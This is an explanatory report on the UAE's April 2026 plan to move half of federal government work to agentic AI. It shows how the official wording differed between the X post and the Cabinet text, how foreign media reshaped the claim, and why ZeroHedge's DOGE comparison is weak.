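# How the world's media received the UAE's claim to be the first government run at scale by autonomous AI

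## What did the UAE announce in April 2026?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven Gulf emirates, including Abu Dhabi and Dubai. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, with little or no human involvement in each step. He said the move would make the UAE the first government in the world to operate at such a scale through autonomous systems.

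Media outlets abroad repeated the claim, and commentators praised or doubted it. Sheikh Mohammed made the announcement in two versions that commit the government to different things, so judging these reactions requires reading both versions carefully.

### From chatbot to agent

The UAE Government (2026) describes agentic AI on its public information portal as a system that understands a request, works out the steps needed and uses the available tools to complete them. A licence application shows how this differs from the chatbots many governments already have.

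Suppose a woman wants to open a café. If she asks a chatbot, it tells her which form to use, what the fee is and which documents to attach. She still has to fill in the form herself, get a safety certificate from another agency, upload the papers and pay. An official then reads the file and grants or refuses the licence. The chatbot saves her a search through a website but has no part in the decision.

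With an agent, she types that she wants to open a café at a certain address. The agent confirms her identity and pulls her company record from one agency and the safety certificate from another. It finds no registered lease, so it asks her for the lease. It then takes the fee, checks the file against the rules, and issues the licence or refuses it if the file falls short, all without an official seeing the application.

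The agent could instead do all the same work but stop before the last step and send an officer the file with a recommendation. The licence would then be issued only once the officer approved it. This design is known as a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect. Having an officer review a refusal only after the applicant complains does not meet that definition, because the refusal has already taken effect. In a mixed design, an agent could grant straightforward applications by itself and pass every proposed refusal to an officer.

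In April, Sheikh Mohammed mostly described AI that acts without an official's approval. He said AI models could now "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". He also called AI a partner that would "support decisions", which could mean that a person still makes them, but neither version of the announcement includes an approval step.

Official language since then has been more careful. The portal refers to "authorised" tasks and human support when needed, although an applicant can get help from a person even if no person approved the decision. In August, according to The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026), the UAE's model left officials responsible for judgements on consequential matters. That month the government adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" for the policymaking part of the programme, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track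 for federal Agentic AI project* (2026).

### The post and the Cabinet text

Most readers abroad probably learned of the announcement from Sheikh Mohammed's English post on X. Inc. Arabia's *The UAE Aims To Become World's First Government* (2026) reproduces the post's opening, and Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) quotes the rest. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the longer version of the announcement, in the official account of the Cabinet meeting that Sheikh Mohammed chaired.

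| | Post on X | Cabinet text |
|---|---|---|
| The 50% target | Half of government "will run on Agentic AI" | A framework "aiming to transform" half of government |
| The first-government claim | First "to operate at this scale through autonomous systems" | First "to largely deploy Agentic AI models" |
| The role of AI | "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time" | Recommends, manages operations, acts alone, supports decisions |
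| Yardsticks for performance | Speed of adoption, quality of implementation, mastery of AI | Ability to adopt the change, speed, understanding of the technology, mastery of AI tools |

"Will run on" is a forecast that will prove true or false in April 2028, while "aiming to transform" states an intention. If a government with that intention reached 30%, it would have missed its aim, but its statement would not have been false.

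The two versions also describe different outcomes. A ministry with ten services might place an agent in five of them to check whether applicants have attached the right papers, while officials do everything else. It could fairly say that it had deployed agentic AI across half of its services, but not that half of its services ran on agentic AI, because people would still be doing nearly all of the work.

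The first-government claim weakens in the same way. The UAE would need agents doing the work in half of its government to be the first government that operates at this scale through autonomous systems. It would need much less to be the first to "largely deploy" agentic models, though how much less is hard to tell, because "largely" could mean "for the most part" or only "on a large scale". Both versions are also claims about the future, since Sheikh Mohammed said that the UAE would become first by carrying out the plan, not that autonomous systems were already running half of the government.

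The difference may exist only because the social media post condenses the Cabinet statement. The statement also makes bold claims, calling the framework a world first and giving its purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Still, an outlet that relied on the post alone had a firmer promise to report than one that read the longer statement.

Officials later moved towards the firmer reading. In May the Cabinet spoke of "at least" 50%, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. By September the portal stated that the framework "mandates" agentic AI in half of government by 2028.

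### Half of what?

Neither version explains how to count the 50% across sectors, services and operations, which are different kinds of unit. A sector such as health contains many services, a service can involve dozens of operations, and some operations, such as payroll, don't serve applicants. Sheikh Mohammed could have meant half of each or half of all three combined.

It matters a good deal whether half is measured by services or by transactions. The Dubai Media Office has reported 1,633 digital services across federal entities and more than 308 million digital transactions. Half of the services would be 817, and ministries could get there by converting the ones that hardly anybody uses. If transactions are counted instead, half would be about 154 million, and converting a few very busy services might be enough. Either way, someone would still have to decide how much of a service an agent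 must handle before the service counts as converted.

Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, came closest to defining the goal on 20 May, in a speech to more than 400 senior officials. According to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), he set one 50% target for government services and another for internal operations, including human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit. Under those targets, the government would not be able to reach the goal through back-office work alone. But in the same speech he spoke of 50% of "our government work", which is different from both.

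The wording has kept changing. In November, Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, who is also a federal deputy prime minister, spoke of "sectors, services and processes", according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). The Cabinet had approved a full strategy for agentic AI two days earlier. The targets Gokulan lists from the strategy cover training, speed, accuracy and secure hosting, but include no rule for counting the half.

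Ministries may do some of the counting. Under the framework that the Cabinet approved in May, each ministry or federal entity forms a team, headed by its minister or chief, which sets targets and chooses the indicators for judging the change. Unless the Cabinet also applies a common measure, ministers will be judged by indicators they helped to choose.

Under the Cabinet text, the rollout covers "ministries and federal entities". These are the national ministries and agencies that make up the federal government, with about 80,000 employees. Each of the seven emirates also has its own government, which the 50% target does not cover. The post does not qualify the word "government", so a reader abroad could easily take it to mean every public office in the country.

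The larger emirates run their own AI programmes. Dubai has an agentic AI accelerator that will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which the emirate's crown prince chairs, first used an agentic AI platform in a meeting in September, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). Abu Dhabi's government services app, TAMM, is also outside the federal programme.

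The two levels are easy to confuse, partly because the same people hold office at both. Sheikh Mohammed is prime minister of the federation and ruler of Dubai, and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also ruler of Abu Dhabi. Dubai's media office also publishes the federal Cabinet's statements. Even the regional press confuses the two. Fast Company Middle East's *UAE's AI system to save 250,000 work hours and shape cabinet decisions* (2025) presented a fully AI-powered government by 2027, a goal from Abu Dhabi's own digital strategy, as an aim of the whole country.

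### Who is in charge, and what they promised

Sheikh Mohammed announced the plan as a directive of the president. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president, deputy prime minister and chairman of the Presidential Court, oversees it. Al Gergawi chairs the taskforce that carries it out, and dedicated teams in each ministry and federal entity report to him, according to Inc. Arabia. Within days, Sheikh Mohammed also renamed a ministerial council chaired by Sheikh Mansour as the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development.

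For two years the government will assess ministers and directors general on how readily and how fast they adopt agentic AI, and on their own mastery of the tools. The post also lists "quality of implementation". That might cover error rates, successful appeals and public satisfaction, but nobody on 23 April mentioned these as measures of a minister's performance. As announced, the scheme gives ministers a clearer incentive to move quickly than to slow down.

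The Cabinet text describes a phased start across ministries and federal entities, with continuous assessment of performance and impact, followed by a wider rollout. It does not specify how many phases there will be, when each would end, or what result would stop one. The government also promised lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services, but gave no figures for them. It said it would train all federal employees in AI.

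At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved several less prominent measures that affect whether agents can work at all. The café agent above, for example, is of little use if it cannot read another agency's records. One new policy makes digital records the official source of core government data. Another has agencies collect each piece of information once and share it securely, including between federal and local bodies. A guide for digital projects recommends feasibility studies and pilots.

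The government set the target and the date before it had worked out much of the method. About three weeks after the announcement, Al Gergawi briefed Sheikh Mohammed on progress. The work he described consisted of "identifying the requirements and mechanisms" needed to reach 50%, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*.

### Earlier steps

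The Cabinet text presents the plan as the next stage in 20 years of digital government. Those years produced UAE Pass, a national system for verifying identity online, which agents can use to confirm who a user is. In 2017 the UAE launched a national AI strategy and appointed a Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. It says it was the first country to appoint one.

In 2025 the government began to bring AI closer to its own decisions. That April the Cabinet approved a system to track the effects of laws, recommend changes and speed up drafting by as much as 70%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*, a newsletter item written with AI assistance. In July Sheikh Mohammed launched another system, which processes more than 150 million data points a month to track how well federal bodies perform. A federal white paper presented at Davos in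 January 2026 described AI-assisted lawmaking at length. Marie Chowdhry, a Dubai-based lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, read it as keeping an authorised person in command at every critical point.

These systems analyse, draft and advise, and officials then act. Handing over the acting as well was the new element in April 2026.

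The government had already decided in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. This was less radical than it sounds, because the system would inform ministers' decisions without taking any itself. It is unclear whether the system joined the Cabinet on time. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that Sheikh Mohammed unveiled an AI adviser to the Cabinet in September 2026. This could be the promised system, eight months late, or a separate one.

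## What did news outlets around the world repeat, and what did they change?

Sheikh Mohammed made his announcement on a Thursday afternoon, and outlets in India and Lebanon had reported it by that night. Most outlets abroad did little reporting of their own. They copied or paraphrased his words, and changed the meaning when they translated them, shortened them and added headlines. By Friday a Belarusian site had told readers that the UAE was handing the country's governance to AI.

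About twenty English-language reports and blog posts from outside the UAE show what outlets repeated and what they changed. They are a small sample of the coverage and include nothing from Russian, Israeli, Romanian or French outlets. One or two articles cannot represent a country's press, so a country's name here only identifies where an outlet comes from.

### Two routes out of the UAE

Khaleej Times, a Dubai daily, published its report at 3:40 pm on 23 April. The report followed the English post on X almost word for word, then added background from the longer Cabinet text, including the phased start across ministries and federal entities. It left out the Cabinet's phrase "aiming to transform", so readers got the firmer promise made in the post.

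Khaleej Times also repeated the first-government claim from Sheikh Mohammed's post in its own voice, writing that the new model "will make the UAE the first government globally" to operate at this scale, although in April 2026 this was still a forecast.

Rawat (2026), in *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Announces 50% UAE Government Services*, ran nearly the same opening for the Indian channel NewsX a day later. The article replaced "Agentic AI" with "Artificial Intelligence" and dropped "autonomous" from one sentence, so that the UAE would be the first government to operate at this scale "through systems", a phrase that could describe any government. In Pakistan, Aaj News' *UAE to run 50% of govt services on AI within two years* also followed the English post, but attributed the claim to officials.

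Fifteen minutes after Khaleej Times, another Dubai outlet, Emirates247, published a different text in *50% of government services to run on AI in 2 years* (2026), which it also attributed to Sheikh Mohammed's X account. Phrases such as "the first UAE government in the world" read like a hurried translation from Arabic. In this text the new system "aims to transform" half of government, and the rest is much closer to the Cabinet text than to the English post. Sheikh Mohammed seems to have posted the softer version in Arabic and the firmer one in English on the same day, so an outlet that credits "the X post" could have used either.

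The Lebanese daily Annahar, which probably used the Arabic version, published one of the mildest reports of the day. *UAE launches new government system to accelerate AI driven transformation* (2026) appeared that evening with pictures of the post. It kept the word "aims" and listed what AI can do in the same order as Emirates247's text, but dropped the words "without human intervention".

Other outlets got the story from Gulf News, also in Dubai. Azerbaijan's state news agency, AZERTAC, and the Belarusian site Charter 97 both credit Gulf News in articles that appeared on 24 April, *UAE to move 50% of government services to AI within two years* and *UAE Head Announces Handing Over The Country's Governance To AI* (2026), respectively.

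AZERTAC quoted Sheikh Mohammed as writing on X that the UAE "will shift 50 per cent of government services to autonomous AI". That sentence is in neither the English post nor Emirates247's version of the other post. It resembles the opening of *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services*, Varghese's explainer for Gulf News, which describes a plan to "shift 50% of government services to AI". Perhaps an outlet put quotation marks around a journalist's summary, though it is unclear which outlet. AZERTAC also quoted one passage about AI's abilities twice, in different translations, as though they were separate remarks.

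### How small edits changed the role of people

The Uzbek site Darakchi published a short item, *Half of public administration in the UAE will be transferred*, whose wording is very close to Charter 97's. Darakchi may have used Charter 97, or both may have used another report. Comparing these texts with the Cabinet text shows that two statements changed as outlets rewrote them.

| | What AI does | How big the project is |
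|---|---|---|
| Dubai Media Office (Cabinet text) | Can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention"; will "support decisions" | Sheikh Mohammed calls it "the largest transformative government project" |
| AZERTAC | Can execute tasks independently, manage processes and support decision-making | "What he described as" one of the largest such projects |
| Charter 97 | Can take part in decision-making "without human intervention" | "The authorities expect" it to be one of the largest |
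| Darakchi | Will take part in decision-making "without human intervention" | "Experts consider" it one of the largest |

The Cabinet text contains two separate ideas about AI: it can carry out a series of steps alone, and it will help people to decide. By the last row, these have merged into a forecast that AI will take part in government decisions with no person involved. Sheikh Mohammed did say something close to this in the English post, which describes AI that "decides", but these outlets seem to have reached it by rearranging the Cabinet's softer wording.

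The change in the last column is worse. Darakchi attributed Sheikh Mohammed's opinion of his own project to unnamed experts, so a reader would take it for an independent assessment.

Some outlets softened the original claim instead. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026), from the news site of India's state radio, said the systems would execute "routine tasks" and make decisions with "minimal human intervention". Sheikh Mohammed had not limited AI to routine tasks, and he had said "without" human intervention, not "minimal". Fox News in the United States also wrote of "minimal human input". Both reports understate what he said in April, though they may describe what the UAE builds better than his words do, because officials have since become more careful about the role of people.

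### From half of the services to an "AI-run government"

Most editors shortened the phrase "sectors, services and operations" to fit their headlines. Khaleej Times, Emirates247, Aaj News, AZERTAC and News On AIR kept only "services". Others kept only "operations", including BeInCrypto (*UAE Orders 50% of Government Operations to Run on Agentic AI*) and Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*).

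"Services" suggests visas and licences, while "operations" includes back-office work. The foreign press is hardly to blame for shortening the target, because Emirati officials do the same. In October the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, spoke of delivering half of federal government services through AI agents, according to the Arabic-language daily Emarat Al Youm, *عمر العلماء* (خليل, 2026).

Other headlines left out the word "services" and referred only to the government. A Canadian site published The Deep Dive's *UAE Announces Plan to Run Half Its Government on AI*. In the technology press, The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* went a little further by using "run by" instead of "run on". "Run by" implies that the agents are in charge, whereas an airline that runs on booking software is still run by its managers. Aaj News used both phrases, with "run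 on" in its headline and "run by" in its first sentence.

The last change was to drop the figure of half from the headline. On the evening of the announcement, the Indian magazine Business Today published *World's first AI-run government?* (2026). The question mark leaves the matter open, and the article gives the figure correctly. On 4 May, another Indian outlet, Punjab Kesari, ran *UAE Targets AI-Run Government in 2 Years* (2026) without a question mark, though the article also gives the figure as half.

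Charter 97 has the most extreme headline. Read with the line beneath it, "For two years", it describes a temporary transfer of power to a machine, but the article describes a plan to move up to half of services and operations to AI within two years. The headline also calls Sheikh Mohammed "UAE Head", although the president is the head of state.

In an AI-run government, AI would presumably set policy or allocate the budget. Neither version of the April announcement takes these powers away from ministers. Readers who saw only the headlines would have missed this, but Business Today's article gave a fair idea of the plan.

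Individual editors' choices seem to have affected the claim's wording more than copying between outlets or the text each outlet started from. The claim did not grow steadily as it was copied. "AI-run government" was in print within hours, but three weeks later CDO Magazine still told data executives in *UAE Targets 50% Government Operations to Run on Agentic AI* (2026) that the UAE was "aiming" for half of all federal government operations. The starting text doesn't explain the differences either, since Charter 97 put a stronger headline on the softer version, while Aaj News based a fairly restrained report on the firmer one.

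Outlets also disagreed about how firm the target was. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote that the UAE "orders" the change. The Deep Dive said no other country had set a "binding national target" on this scale, which implies that the UAE had. Business Today praised a "strict two-year deadline" and "measurable goals". In April these descriptions went further than the Cabinet text, which calls the target an aim, but official wording has since moved closer to them.

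Charter 97 and SceneNow's *AI to Power Half of UAE Government Services Within Two Years* made the opposite error and understated the target by writing "up to" half. That wording makes half the maximum, so a government that converted only 5% of its services would meet it.

### How a federal plan became one for Dubai

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, hosts an online monitor of AI incidents. The monitor's entry on the announcement, *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI*, lists a BeInCrypto article of 23 April with the headline "Dubai Will be Run By AI Agents, Says UAE Government". On BeInCrypto's own page, the headline is the one about the UAE and half of government operations, and the text repeatedly calls the operations federal. Most likely, BeInCrypto replaced its first headline and the monitor kept the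 old one, though the Dubai headline could have been the later one.

The Dubai headline is wrong in almost every part. The 50% target does not cover Dubai's own government. The headline also omits the 50% figure and attributes to the UAE government a statement about Dubai that appears in neither version of the announcement. These errors would mislead readers about what will change. For example, Dubai's own government licenses most businesses in the emirate, so the federal government could meet its target without changing how someone there gets permission to open a restaurant.

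An editor abroad could easily mistake the UAE's plan for Dubai's, because Sheikh Mohammed is both the country's prime minister and Dubai's ruler, and the city is better known than the country. A commentary from the US financial site ZeroHedge, reposted as *UAE To Move 50% Of Government Services To AI By 2028*, also credits the plan to Dubai.

News On AIR wrote that the federal plan "positions" the emirate of Abu Dhabi's pledge to become a fully AI-native government by 2027 as part of a national strategy. The Cabinet text does not mention that pledge. A reader in India could easily conclude that the 2027 target applied to the whole UAE.

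### Whose opinions did the reports include?

On the day of the announcement, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the English post in full under the title *From the UAE*, adding a link and one sentence of opinion. The blogger grants that such pronouncements usually contain some public relations, and continues: "I do not think this one is only PR." The blogger thinks the government means at least part of what it announced, but gives no reason and makes no prediction. A reader could agree and still expect the UAE to fall far short of half. Most of the news reports offered less of a judgement than this.

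For outside reaction, Charter 97 quoted Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, who had commented under Sheikh Mohammed's post. Durov called the decision "amazing" and wrote that the UAE "is becoming invincible". Telegram has its headquarters in Dubai, so he is not a neutral observer.

The Deep Dive added a World Economic Forum finding that 90% of respondents worldwide were willing to use an AI agent to deal with public services. It also reported an argument from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that governments which prepare well for agentic AI stand to attract investment and set a model for others. It closed with an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 40% of today's AI agents will not survive to 2027. As The Deep Dive presents them, these are general points about AI agents, not assessments of the UAE's plan. The site also gives the UAE's own deadline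 as 2027, but two years from April 2026 is April 2028.

Fox News gave the most space to doubts, in a column by its consumer technology writer, Kurt Knutsson. He lists worries about accountability, privacy, bias and trust, but attributes them to "critics" and "some experts" without naming any. He also writes that the UAE has "put a detailed plan in place", but in mid-May Al Gergawi's taskforce was still working out what the plan would require.

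Punjab Kesari's article opens with the same points as Knutsson's column, in the same order: the UAE is being aggressive while other governments are still talking, success could give a preview of public services beyond the Middle East, and problems could show the dangers. Outlets evidently paraphrased one another's caution as well as the announcement.

The table compares eleven of the reports. "Outside voice" means anyone other than the UAE government and the outlet's own writer. The Fox News row quotes the article's opening, and the rows for Aaj News, Darakchi and The Deep Dive have no dates because their articles are undated.

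| Outlet | Country | Date (2026) | Headline wording | Source relied on | Outside voice | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Today | India | 23 April | "World's first AI-run government?" | Sheikh Mohammed's statement | None | A question mark |
| News On AIR | India | 24 April | "UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI" | None named | None | None |
| Aaj News | Pakistan | – | "UAE to run 50% of govt services on AI" | Unnamed officials; wording of the English post | None | None |
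| Annahar | Lebanon | 23 April | "UAE launches new government system" | X post | None | None |
| Darakchi | Uzbekistan | – | "Half of public administration in the UAE will be transferred" | None named | Unnamed "experts" | None |
| AZERTAC | Azerbaijan | 24 April | "UAE to move 50% of government services to AI" | Gulf News | None | None |
| Charter 97 | Belarus | 24 April | "Handing Over The Country's Governance To AI" | Gulf News | Pavel Durov | None |
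| The Deep Dive | Canada | – | "Plan to Run Half Its Government on AI" | X post | Published research on AI agents | Gartner's estimate |
| Fox News | United States | Early May | "across half of its government operations" | The announcement | Unnamed critics and supporters | Accountability, privacy, bias, trust |
| BeInCrypto | International | 23 April | "UAE Orders 50% of Government Operations to Run on Agentic AI" | The announcement | None | None |
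| Marginal Revolution | United States | 23 April | "From the UAE" | English X post, in full | None | Allows for some PR |

Durov is the only named outsider in these eleven reports who reacts to the plan itself, and he does so in two short remarks on social media. Trade and lifestyle outlets sometimes did better, and both Computer Weekly and SceneNow drew on people who work in the industry.

The OECD's monitor can make thin reporting look like plenty of evidence. It lists five items about the plan, all dated 23 April. One is the Marginal Revolution post, which consists almost entirely of Sheikh Mohammed's words and so confirms only that he wrote them. An automated system wrote a separate risk assessment for each item and classed the plan as an "AI hazard", meaning that it could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so. The monitor carries a warning that its contents should not be taken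 as the OECD's official views.

### What happened to the claim to be first?

All of the reports in the table give the share as 50% or half, but only six repeat the UAE's first-government claim: Business Today, Aaj News, AZERTAC, The Deep Dive, BeInCrypto and Marginal Revolution. None of the six states it as fact. Aaj News attributes it with "Officials said" and The Deep Dive with "its leadership says". Business Today and AZERTAC treat being first as an aim, BeInCrypto writes that the UAE is "positioning itself" as the first, and Marginal Revolution quotes the post. Only Khaleej Times and outlets that borrowed its wording, such as NewsX, asserted the claim in their own voice.

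Four of the six changed "first government" to "first country" or "first nation". This makes the claim easier to defend, because cities, provinces and emirates have governments too. If Abu Dhabi met its own 2027 goal, its government could operate at this scale before the federal one did. The federal government would then not be the first government to do so, but the UAE could still be the first country.

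BeInCrypto and The Deep Dive themselves made the related claim that no other government had set a comparable target. A reporter could check that in April 2026 because it concerned governments' plans. Whether the UAE will be the first to run half of its government with autonomous AI depends on what it and other governments achieve by 2028.

The outlets also left out important details. Only AZERTAC and The Deep Dive mention that the rollout will proceed in phases with continuous assessment, the closest thing to a safeguard in the announcement. None of the eleven mentions the policies on digital records and data sharing that the Cabinet approved at the same meeting. None asks how anyone will count the half, though a reporter without expertise or contacts in the Gulf could have raised that question by reading the phrase "sectors, services and operations" carefully.

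### A deadline that keeps moving

The phrase "within two years" was accurate on 23 April but became less so as outlets kept repeating it without a starting date. The Indian news agency ANI used it on 10 August, in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), when about twenty months remained. The site NewKerala put "by 2026" in its page title for the article, a deadline that would have left less than five months.

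In November, 17 companies and other partners joined FedAI, the platform on which federal bodies will build their agents. Faisal (2026) reported this in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, published on the Pakistani site Paktechstan on 29 November. The article again described the goal as two years away, although the UAE had less than 17 months left.

The Emirati press is no more careful. The National's *UAE to launch new AI-powered government model within two years* (2026) put the launch in the future, though Sheikh Mohammed had written "we launch". In October Al Olama spoke of the coming two years, which taken literally would move the deadline from April to October 2028. He may only have been repeating a slogan, but if ministers keep using the phrase this way, the government could miss the April deadline and still say it is on schedule.

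BeInCrypto and the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* avoid the sliding date by writing "by 2028", but that could mean either before 2028 begins or before it ends.

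## Why did some commentators welcome it as a cure for government bloat?

Unlike Marginal Revolution, the financial site ZeroHedge explained why it favoured the plan. *UAE To Move 50% Of Government Services To AI By 2028*, published late on 24 April 2026 under the pen name Tyler Durden, welcomed the plan as a remedy for governments that the site considers bloated and corrupt. One post is weak evidence of a wider mood, but its argument might seem natural to anyone who dislikes bureaucracy.

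### What ZeroHedge added to the official story

Roughly five-sixths of ZeroHedge's post repeats material from the UAE's government and press. It quoted Sheikh Mohammed's English post and, like Khaleej Times, asserted the first-government claim without attributing it. ZeroHedge credited Khaleej Times with a passage on 20 years of digital government that also appears in the Cabinet text. An uncredited passage on the UAE's digital infrastructure matches Varghese's explainer for Gulf News almost word for word. Readers could easily mistake the remark that the UAE "is moving faster than most" for an American site's own assessment, but a Dubai newspaper had published the same words.

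ZeroHedge contributed about 120 words of its own, calling the plan "arguably the best use of the new technology yet" in a world full of debt, "government bloat and corruption". After the official promise to train employees in AI, it commented that they "are supposed to train their own replacements". It ended by hoping that AI would succeed where the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led in 2025, had failed.

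ZeroHedge did not set this out as an argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Governments employ too many people, which is a large part of why they are in debt.
2. DOGE failed because officials sabotaged it.
3. AI can get past that resistance.
4. The UAE's AI agents will replace officials.

### What DOGE cut

DOGE is an odd example of a failure to cut staff. WTOP's *DOGE cut jobs, but did it cut government spending?* cites an estimate by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that US federal employment fell by about 271,000 jobs, or 9%, in ten months. That is more than three times the UAE's federal workforce. Other counts range from about 200,000 departures, in The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Is Officially Done* (2026), to the US personnel office's figure of some 317,000 by the end of 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025). The counts probably differ partly because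 only some subtract new hires.

Nowrasteh also concluded that the job cuts made no real difference to government spending. The Fiscal Times notes that the US budget is largely determined by an ageing population, the military, healthcare and interest payments. A government still has to pay pensions after dismissing the clerks who process them. At least in the United States, cutting staff does little to reduce debt. ZeroHedge offered no evidence that the UAE's federal government has too many employees, or that its payroll has put it in debt.

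DOGE said it had saved $215 billion, about 3% of the federal government's yearly spending of roughly $7 trillion. Musk had first promised $2 trillion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the $110 billion that DOGE attributed to contracts, grants and leases. According to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), contracts that agencies had wholly or partly terminated accounted for only 43% of the savings claimed on contracts. DOGE listed $1.7 billion in savings from a military health contract that nobody had terminated or reduced. For grants, GAO could not verify the method behind 96% of the claimed savings.

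One Air Force contract shows how a cut can be reversed. Officials removed more than $28 million of optional work from a $43.5 million contract for modernising financial management, and DOGE reported the saving. Officials later extended the contract by six months, then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to complete the same work.

DOGE also cut staff, but the work they did remained. The Fiscal Times reports that the US tax agency laid off more than a quarter of its employees and then received permission to hire 8,000 people quickly. The health department shed about 10,000 jobs in 2025 and planned to hire 12,000 people in 2026.

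The Washington Times (2026) gives a more favourable account of DOGE. DOGE digitised a federal retirement system that had relied on 26,000 filing cabinets in a disused Pennsylvania mine. The newspaper also quotes an assessment that DOGE set off a wider push to cut spending, though it is hard to know how much Congress would have cut anyway. The retirement project resembles the UAE's plan more than anything else DOGE did, because it changed how the work gets done.

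### Did officials sabotage it?

ZeroHedge wrote that DOGE came to "an abrupt halt last summer" because the "deep state" would fight to the death, "or at least hire assassins", to protect itself. The deep state is a supposed network of officials who secretly work against elected leaders. ZeroHedge gave no evidence of sabotage or assassins, and named no official or incident.

ZeroHedge was only partly right to declare DOGE dead in April 2026, because it had faded badly but had not formally ended. Musk left in May 2025, when his 130 days as a special government employee ran out. DOGE carried on without him and kept adding to its published list of savings until January 2026. Its temporary organisation expired on 4 July 2026, the date President Trump had set in the order creating it.

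DOGE met resistance, most of it public. Federal workers, states and activists filed lawsuits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). Unions also fought the cuts. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) reports that the political leaders of federal agencies struggled with DOGE for control, so some of the opposition came from within the administration.

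A better version of ZeroHedge's complaint comes from Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He told Bogardus and Waldman that statutes, civil service rules, litigation, congressional interests and "entrenched constituencies" protect much of the administrative state. He thinks lasting reform means changing those institutions. This explains DOGE's troubles without a conspiracy, but it also weakens the hope that AI will do better. An AI agent can apply a statute faster than a clerk but cannot repeal it, and an agency run by software must still obey a court order to restore a programme.

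The UAE's leaders have fewer such obstacles. In *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026), Lisa Lyons of the consultancy Mercer argues that the country can align policy, staff and services faster than many larger governments. *Abu Dhabi’s AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) goes further, describing the emirate's system as one that "no democracy can copy". That seems too strong a claim about the technology, since a democracy can build an app that renews identity cards, but it is more plausible about the speed, because a US president cannot simply direct every agency, court and legislator to cooperate. If the UAE meets its target, its chain of command may deserve as much credit as AI, and Americans hoping for a better DOGE would learn little from it.

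### Fewer staff, or the same staff doing more?

The UAE promised to lower operating costs but not to cut staff. In the April Cabinet text, Sheikh Mohammed said the government was "proud of all its employees" and would train them to manage the project. A month later Al Gergawi, who runs the project, told senior officials that AI liberates people rather than replacing them, Aletihad reported. He spoke of giving people more time for their families, creativity and starting businesses.

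He also said the goal of the training was to give 80,000 federal employees the productive capacity of 800,000. That figure could support both ZeroHedge's hope and the government's reassurance. If each employee did ten times as much and the workload stayed the same, 8,000 people would be enough. To keep all 80,000 busy, the government would need to find ten times as much useful work, and Al Gergawi did not say where that work would come from.

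The figure may be more of a slogan than a forecast. In the same speech, he cited studies in which AI raised productivity by more than 40% in some sectors. A 40% gain would let 80,000 employees do the work of about 112,000.

The strategy the Cabinet approved in November aims to cut the time needed for government operations by at least half, but none of the targets Gokulan lists from it is for headcount. An office of 100 people that needs half as long for each file could manage with 50, or keep all 100 and clear its backlog. In its April and May texts, the Cabinet neither chooses between these options nor guarantees anyone's job. The government could also shrink its payroll without dismissing anyone by leaving posts empty when people retire.

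The government has committed to large-scale training. The programme that the Cabinet approved in May covers everyone from ministers to new employees, in five categories: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. According to the Dubai Media Office, a digital platform that uses AI agents will adapt the lessons to each employee's role and skill. Al Gergawi said the government would link training directly to promotions, appointments and performance evaluation.

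In November the government enlisted nine companies to run courses, labs and workshops. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists them as Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. Ata describes the partnerships as building expertise among "Emirati" federal employees, so it is unclear whether foreign staff will get the same help.

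Some of these companies also sell the technology. Presight says it already processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government, according to The National (2026). This makes ZeroHedge's joke about replacements a little more apt, though the joke misdescribes the training, which is meant to teach people to use AI tools. Vasudha Khandeparkar, an AI and data expert whom Ibrahim interviewed, said employees are best placed to catch what AI systems miss, because "they know the edge cases". When officials explain those cases to the people building an agent, they share some of the knowledge that made their jobs hard to automate.

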